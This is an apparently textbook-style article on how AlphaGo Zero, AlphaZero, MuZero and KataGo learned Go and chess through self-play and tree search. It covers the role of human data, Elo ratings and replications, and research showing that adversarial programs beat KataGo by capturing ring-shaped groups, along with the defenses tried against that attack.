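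The best-understood failure comes from running too few simulations for the number of moves. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. With two simulations, AlphaZero's formula visits only the first two moves, so the program plays one of them and scores 0. Training on the resulting visit shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 makes the winning move even less likely to be visited next time. With the formula's exploration constant c set to 1, the fourth simulation would have reached the winning move, which would have had 7 visits after ten simulations.

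In 9×9 Go, which has up to 82 possible moves, Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move. Their version learned with only two. It randomly samples moves according to the network's probabilities, without repeats, and combines the search results with those same probabilities. They proved that this gives a policy at least as good as the network's on average, if the values of the moves are correct. On the full board with 400 simulations, their version matched or exceeded MuZero, so MuZero's difficulty with learning largely disappears when the search is big enough.

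A small search can also give the network a less informative training target, even when it visits every move. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the visit shares approximate the policy with the highest average Q after subtracting a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of simulations N grows, so a longer search relies more on its own results and less on the priors.

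For the two-move search above, the exact solution is about 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, while the visits gave 0.4 and 0.6. The visit counts lag because a search that finds a good move needs many more simulations before the counts reflect it. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the policy that makes all the scores Q + U equal. In the example, both scores would be about 0.42. The scores in the table keep crossing because each visit to a move lowers its bonus.

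A program can sometimes learn even with too few simulations to try every possible action. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero improved quickly with six simulations per move, although there were eight possible actions. But no finite number of simulations guarantees perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews work suggesting that programs of this kind can become strong players without mastering games whose best moves depend on a pattern across the whole position. Starting every self-play game from the opening position can make this harder, because the program then trains less on important positions deep in the game.

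### Testing each new network

After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's newest network against the best one so far. The new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games before it could generate self-play games. Similarly, in Samuel's checkers program, Beta adopted Alpha's formula after losing to it. Samuel's program also learned from those games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's test games were separate from its training games.

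The larger sample makes the test much stricter. In a single game without draws, a player that is no better than its opponent wins half the time. Over 400 games, it passes the 55% mark only about 2% of the time. Small improvements usually fail too, since a network that would win 52% of its games in the long run passes only about one time in ten. Training still continued from a failed network's weights, and the next version got its own test. The first AlphaGo Zero run had 700,000 training steps, which implies about 280,000 test games on top of 4.9 million games of self-play.

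AlphaZero, the program that extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), did not require a new network to pass a test match before using it for self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version for self-play. Anthony and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the test in Hex and did not find it necessary. KataGo kept a weaker test, which required a new network to win 100 of 200 games. A network of equal strength passes it about half the time.

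AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's test, which required a new network to beat the current best before replacing it. Its training still reached similar strength in every independent run, according to the final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. This is good evidence that the test was a precaution the method can work without. Samuel's checkers program probably needed its own test more, because Alpha, the version that learned, changed its formula after every move based on an unreliable signal, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned from positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.

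### What AlphaZero and MuZero left out

AlphaZero uses the same loss and the same basic search as AlphaGo Zero, but relies on fewer facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero doesn't use it in any of its three games. AlphaZero also counts a draw as 0, so v estimates the average result and not just the chance of winning. DeepMind used the same settings for every game except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule of training step sizes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a general method could also be a strong one.

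AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search tree: working out the position after a move, excluding illegal moves and recognizing when the game is over. MuZero uses learned predictions for all three.

The first part of MuZero's network turns the observed board or screen into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The second part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third part gives p and v for each hidden state, so the tree search can proceed as before without producing a board. In training, MuZero follows the moves of a recorded game for five steps and adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the search probabilities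 and results from that game. The hidden state does not have to resemble the real position, and it can leave out whatever does not help with these predictions.

MuZero learns to give almost no probability to illegal moves, because they never occur in the games it trains on. It also learns to keep predicting the same result when a simulation continues past the end of a game. With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it also played better with longer searches, up to 10 seconds per move, although its searches in training took about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, longer searches helped much less, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

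Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the game rules. That is true of how it looks ahead during a search, but its self-play training still depends on real games run by software that applies the rules. This software lists the legal moves at the start of each search, carries out the chosen move, ends the game and reports who won.

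## What AlphaGo Zero's results show about human data

DeepMind tested the value of human games by training two networks of the same design. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from self-play. DeepMind trained the other to predict the moves in amateur games from the KGS server, then paired it with a similar search. The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

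The human-trained network remained better at predicting people. In a separate set of professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. The self-taught network was better at predicting who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The text of the paper's manuscript credits the human-trained network with the better predictions of results, but these are the errors in its table.)

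### Why predicting people and playing well came apart

Suppose that in some position 60% of people choose move A, which wins 45% of the time, and 10% choose move B, which wins 55% of the time. A network that always picks A matches people six times as often as one that always picks B, but it wins less often. Training a network to imitate people favors A because it is popular, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training favors B if the search finds that B leads to better positions.

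The human-trained network also had less data for learning to judge who was winning. To keep it from memorizing the results of its limited set of games, Silver and colleagues gave those results only a hundredth of their usual weight in training. Self-play produced enough new games that this precaution was unnecessary.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero also kept getting stronger after its agreement with professionals' moves leveled off. Agreement stopped rising at about 46% after 125,000 training steps, but the program improved for most of the remaining 1.4 million steps. Stronger versions did not necessarily play less like people. A larger and stronger version of AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the three-day version.

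The two networks in DeepMind's comparison learned from different amounts of data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while earlier versions had learned from about 100,000 amateur games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*. The experiment therefore can't show what a network would have learned from 4.9 million human games of higher quality. Professionals could not have supplied that many. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed 71 years of professional play, which came to roughly 100,000 games, as many as AlphaGo Zero played in about an hour and a half.

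### Matches and ratings

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched the two programs under the conditions of the 2016 match, with two hours per player plus three extra 60-second periods. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

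For a second run, DeepMind doubled the network from 20 to 40 blocks of layers and trained it for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. With the same time limits, this version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and later that year it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie's reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

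DeepMind also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan is the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

| Program | Elo rating | Learned from | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | Self-play | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs |
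| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Human games, then self-play | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | Self-play | Not given |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 87%, close to the 89 games AlphaGo Zero won in their 100-game match. Without search to look ahead, the same network was rated 2,130 points lower. That rating was still only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan's, so the network alone would score about 37% against that program.

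A rating of 5,185 is hard to relate to human play. No person has rated above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, and only other programs can win often enough against such a strong player to measure its strength. Silver and colleagues anchored the scale with the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. Tian and colleagues explain that one cause of such inflation is testing each version only against its predecessor, since its rating then rises whenever it wins, even if it has become worse against older versions.

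### How much came from the network's design

The 100–0 match is weak evidence about human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design, hand-made input features and rollouts. To isolate the effect of network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games.

AlphaGo Lee's networks were plain stacks of *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. AlphaGo Zero has a *residual* network, in which each block of these layers adds a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly 600 more. AlphaGo Lee's design was therefore about 1,200 points weaker even when it learned from AlphaGo Zero's games.

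The two programs in the table differ by 1,446 points, but the remaining 246 points don't measure how much human data lowered the rating. The top-rated program used a larger network and trained for much longer, and the gains from separate changes don't necessarily sum to the gain from making them together.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 327-point gap. Silver and colleagues do not say how long Master trained, either. Master's defeat is therefore only suggestive evidence that starting from human games did lasting harm.

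Master also shows that a program can start from human games and go far beyond human play if self-play follows. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Quanta Magazine that for a program imitating humans, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans", which is roughly true if the program only imitates. AlphaGo Zero's results more firmly support the conclusion that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go.

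### What it rediscovered, dropped and learned late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of judging which groups of stones can survive. At 70 hours, it played a game that involved several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

AlphaGo Zero found many *joseki*, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later dropped some of them. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation.

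In chess, too, Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaZero preprint that the program independently found each of the 12 most popular human openings and played it frequently at some point in training. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its network's activity, although it had never seen a human game. Much of what people had worked out about these games was evidently sound, since a program that started from random moves arrived at it too.

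AlphaGo Zero learned the *ladder* late, although human beginners learn it early. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the other escapes each time by adding a stone, forming a zigzag across the board. A single stone far away can decide whether the group is captured. People can follow the pattern to the end after seeing a few examples.

Tian and colleagues tested Facebook's program on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. It improved but never mastered them, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced its mistakes without eliminating them. They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize particular cases instead of learning the general rule. The program achieved superhuman results overall without fully learning something that beginners know.

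### Move 37

The most famous move by any of these programs came from AlphaGo Lee, not AlphaGo Zero. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players would normally go at that stage. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it (*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*).

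AlphaGo Lee's policy network learned from human games, so Move 37 does not show what a program can find without them. The program's value network, however, learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind repeated this training several times, using games from the improved program to train the next value network.

A low prior makes a search slow to try a move, but it doesn't rule the move out. Suppose the exploration constant in the search formula is 1. After a million simulations, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. The search will try it once the scores of the more popular moves fall below 0.1, and will keep returning to it if the resulting positions look good. A program that only copied people would almost never have played the move, but AlphaGo could choose it because its search also judged moves by the positions they led to.

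### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that people gave AlphaGo Zero:

- the rules, including which moves are legal and when the game ends
- a precise scoring method, because the usual human ones are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled
- the shape of the board, which the network's input copies
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board, or swapping the colors, leaves the game essentially unchanged.

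DeepMind's researchers borrowed AlphaGo Zero's network design from image recognition. They tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. But they left out even the standard rule that stops Go programs from filling in the spaces that keep their own stones alive.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that DeepMind was wrong to describe this as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. He distinguished four things a mind or program can draw on: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would get almost everything from experience, but AlphaGo Zero began with tree search, convolution, and the rules and symmetries of Go, all supplied by its programmers. Marcus pointed out that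 DeepMind's earlier Atari player had neither game rules nor tree search, and he suspected it would have failed at Go. He concluded that AlphaGo showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Later programs address part of Marcus's criticism. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Marcus also discussed, did not use the Go board's symmetries, yet it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Marcus expected that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. DeepMind's MuZero then handled both with one general method, and it replaced the rules inside its search with a learned model. Marcus also thought AlphaGo was limited to a single board size, but KataGo used one network trained on boards from 9×9 to 19×19.

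However, all of these programs kept tree search and convolution, and MuZero still learned from games in which ordinary software enforced the rules. Marcus was right that none of them was a blank slate. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating fell by 2,130 points without search, which shows how much one built-in method contributed. But tree search contains no information about which Go moves are good, so his criticism applies to the phrase "without human knowledge" in DeepMind's title and doesn't undermine the finding that the program needed no human games.

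In KataGo's experiments, Go-specific knowledge sped up training but was not essential. KataGo's network receives a few hand-made features, including which stones a ladder can capture. When Wu removed these and two small Go-specific shortcuts, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

### Replications and their cost

DeepMind wrote that self-play needed "just a few more hours" of training than learning from human data. That comparison leaves out the number of machines used. If a game lasts 150 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing 4.9 million games one at a time would take more than nine years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed to run over 1,100 searches at once.

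DeepMind had not released its code or trained networks, so other groups rebuilt the method. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 graphics processors for self-play, and their program reached superhuman strength in nine days. The full run took 16 days and produced about 20 million games. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, including the numbers three and five. The prototype had 50 seconds per move, while the players had no time limit and were offered significant extra pay for winning. Tian and colleagues could not reproduce the prototype exactly because they had changed its code during training, but the final version beat it about 60% of the time.

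*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Leela Zero as an open-source program whose supporters donated GPU time. Its training lasted several years and was not entirely independent, because at various points it also used games from Facebook's stronger networks. The Chinese company Tencent built another replication, PhoenixGo, and released a trained network, according to *Learning to Play*.

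KataGo, which later lost to programs that used odd tactics, made the method much cheaper. Wu compared the computing time of three projects:

| Program | Self-play computing time |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, for Go | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and became slightly stronger than Facebook's program, winning 239 of 400 games when both used the same amount of search. One of its most useful changes was to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of ownership shows where it went wrong, which the result alone does not. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long.

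Wu also had KataGo search thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. KataGo therefore finished more games, which provided more data for training its value estimates, and the thorough searches still gave the policy good targets. These savings came from extracting more information from each self-play game, and KataGo still used no human games.

### What people learned from the programs

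Go professionals soon began to study with these programs. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with KataGo's preferred move. For example, if KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's move 52%, the professional scored 97.

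The average quality of human players' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, but rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move to depart from a familiar sequence was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterward, it was only about 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by about 0.60 points.

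Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the professionals' improvement, though they may have memorized some. Shin and colleagues found a similar rise in quality when they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of moves after move 20 also rose, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also got better at responding when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

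The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. KataGo may also favor players who have picked up its style. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence for a causal effect. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters chess plans that AlphaZero had learned. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to plans, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then turned these patterns into puzzles for the grandmasters.

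In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

Each grandmaster attempted one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%, the last a gain of one puzzle. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the answers and 24 of 52 afterward.

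Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call their study small and preliminary in the published version. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict the program, not whether they won more games.

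## How superhuman Go programs still lose: KataGo and its adversaries

In 2022 researchers trained a Go program that beat KataGo in nearly every game but lost to human beginners. KataGo was then the strongest Go program available to the public, but in self-play it had faced only opponents much like itself. A program can beat all such opponents and still lose to one that plays differently.

### Cycling and fictitious play

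Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a learner starts with rock and at each step switches to whatever beats its previous version. It plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and keeps repeating this cycle. Each version always beats the one before it, which looks like constant progress. But the learner is no better after 300 steps than at the start, and an opponent who knows its current choice wins every round.

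In 1951 George Brown published a method called *fictitious play*, in which the learner responds to the average of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the best response to one round of rock is paper. The record is then half rock and half paper. Paper scores 0.5 on average against that record, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the learner plays paper again. The record is now one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and paper and scissors both score 1/3. If the learner always changes its move when two moves score equally, it next plays scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and repeats the cycle.

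After 300 rounds, the learner has played rock 100 times, paper 101 times and scissors 99 times, which is very close to the equilibrium of one-third each. The best response to a player who picks at random in those proportions gains only 1/300 of a point per round. The learner's latest move is as easy to beat as ever, so the protection comes from playing the average of its past versions.

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium in this sense. This does not hold for all games, and even in zero-sum games it requires each new version to be an exact best response to the average of all earlier versions.

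Training a large network meets none of these conditions. Each round of training finds a slightly better policy rather than the best response. The opponent is usually the newest network or a recent one, and the finished program is a single network instead of a mixture of all its predecessors. The proof also assumes the learner can choose a separate response for every situation. A Go network has to evaluate most positions by their similarity to others, and training does little to correct its errors in kinds of positions that its own games rarely reach.

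The attack on KataGo succeeded even though there was some reason to expect strong Go programs to be hard to exploit. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play does not require random choices. Researchers had also argued that games like Go become more *transitive* as players improve (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a pattern to which the attack is a clear exception.

### How the researchers attacked KataGo

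In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. On the board, an adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and receive the output. It could not read the network's weights, and KataGo did not learn during the games.

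The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its own network began with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

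The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones remained in territory that KataGo treated as its own. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and that territory did not count under the rules KataGo had trained on. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86.

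Wang and colleagues stopped this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change. The adversary then lost every game. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different way to win that also worked against KataGo without the repair. Training the second adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it ran 600 simulations per move in these tests.

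| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour for each move on high-end consumer hardware.

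The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS, where it earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It was at a disadvantage in those games because it predicted people's replies with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubted that a better model of people would have helped much.

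Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move, and *Human games*, a collection of the game records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 simulations per move. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against Facebook's ELF OpenGo.

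### The weakness: groups that form a ring

The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Once the ring has no *liberties* (empty points next to its stones) left, the adversary captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small inner group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

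David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network adds up liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself matters. When they broke a ring by changing the color of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the real state of the game barely changed.

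Rings are rare in normal play. Self-play is also unlikely to correct the mistake, because a copy of KataGo that evaluates a ring as safe will tend not to attack it. Tesauro had warned of the same problem in backgammon.

More search helps KataGo but does not eliminate the problem. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to make the decisive move earlier. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for an adversary trained against less search. In five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

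### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring was under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000. It still attacked rings, but in a slightly different way. The extra wins took more computing than before.

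Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same researchers, tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Wu had meanwhile added more ring positions, so that a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from one.

In the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to resist it. While the program trained, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

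The third defense replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional layers work locally, which might explain why it misjudges long rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on its own self-play games, and they estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move.

They then trained new adversaries against each defense. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, supplies the 27% in the table.

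| Defense | Adversary | Defender's simulations | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
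| Nine rounds of training | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. Without that recapture, a group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

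The defenses made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary in the series most of the time, and the new adversary rarely won once the program used 4,096 simulations. But the defenders learned about particular rings, not the general rule. To a person, the variations differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle.

The transformer also lost, so the weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may discourage exploration. Their experiments do not separate the effect of self-play from that of neural networks in general, since all the programs they attacked had learned in much the same way. A fairer test would be to attack an equally strong program trained against more varied opponents.

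In May 2026, KataGo 1.16.5 added experimental support for training transformers, and the project later released a transformer network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, announced in *Transformers are here* that the new network is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. A stronger network may be harder to attack, but Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the new design will remove the weakness. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still have difficulty with.

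### Training against a varied population

DeepMind had already used a broader remedy for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and cannot see everything their opponent does. As in rock-paper-scissors, one army may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind trained its program, AlphaStar, in a *league* of many players.

KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of player:

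- Main agents train against themselves and all past players in the league.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Each player periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. Training against these copies makes a main agent less likely to forget how to beat old strategies, much as fictitious play responds to all of an opponent's past strategies. The exploiters search for weaknesses as KataGo's adversaries do, except that the main agents learn from the defeats. After adding a copy, an exploiter can return to its starting point and look for a different weakness.

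*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

According to Google DeepMind (2019), an early version of AlphaStar learned to imitate human games, and this alone let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" program 95% of the time. Later training also penalized AlphaStar for straying too far from human play. In smaller experiments without any human data, DeepMind's players ended up far weaker. A workable StarCraft strategy takes a long series of coordinated actions, so random play rarely produces one, and players in a league can learn little from each other if none of them has one. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that varied opponents help, but not that a program can learn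 to play well without human data.

A league protects only against the weaknesses that its exploiters find. The nine rounds of training in Go resembled a small league with one exploiter, and every adversary in the series attacked rings of stones. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so finding a more varied set would take a lot of computing. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computing, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, such as the one DeepMind used for the board game Stratego.

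### Whether the losses are only curiosities

KataGo still beats ordinary opponents, including the best ones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against it 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, a report on the first game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes him focusing on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting in the deciding game. Even after winning, he would not say he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

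Shin also said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may be part of the reason. A trap that would fool a person usually fails against another copy of KataGo, so training rarely rewards setting one.

An online post titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* drew on the human victories, and some people objected to its title. One commenter pointed out that the human winners were using a strategy that a program had found with a lot of computation. This is a fair account of how they learned it, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people in normal play, but a person can still beat it with this strategy.

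Elo assigns each player a single rating, which cannot predict the adversary's results against both KataGo and people. Its 97.3% score against KataGo at 4,096 simulations would alone put it about 620 points above KataGo, but its games against people would give it a beginner's rating.

KataGo's weakness appears only in rare positions, so it matters little to someone who uses the program to study ordinary games. But an opponent trying to make KataGo fail can steer the game toward those positions, so the weakness matters much more to someone who has to rely on the program against such an opponent. The opponent does not even need access to the program it attacks, since Pelrine learned the method from games against KataGo and then used it to beat Leela Zero.

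## Diplomacy and Hanabi: when the other players are people

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays an equilibrium policy won't lose to people on average, even if it knows nothing about how they play. But when players can gain by cooperating, the game may have many equilibria, and a program can play one of them perfectly and still do badly because its partner is playing another.

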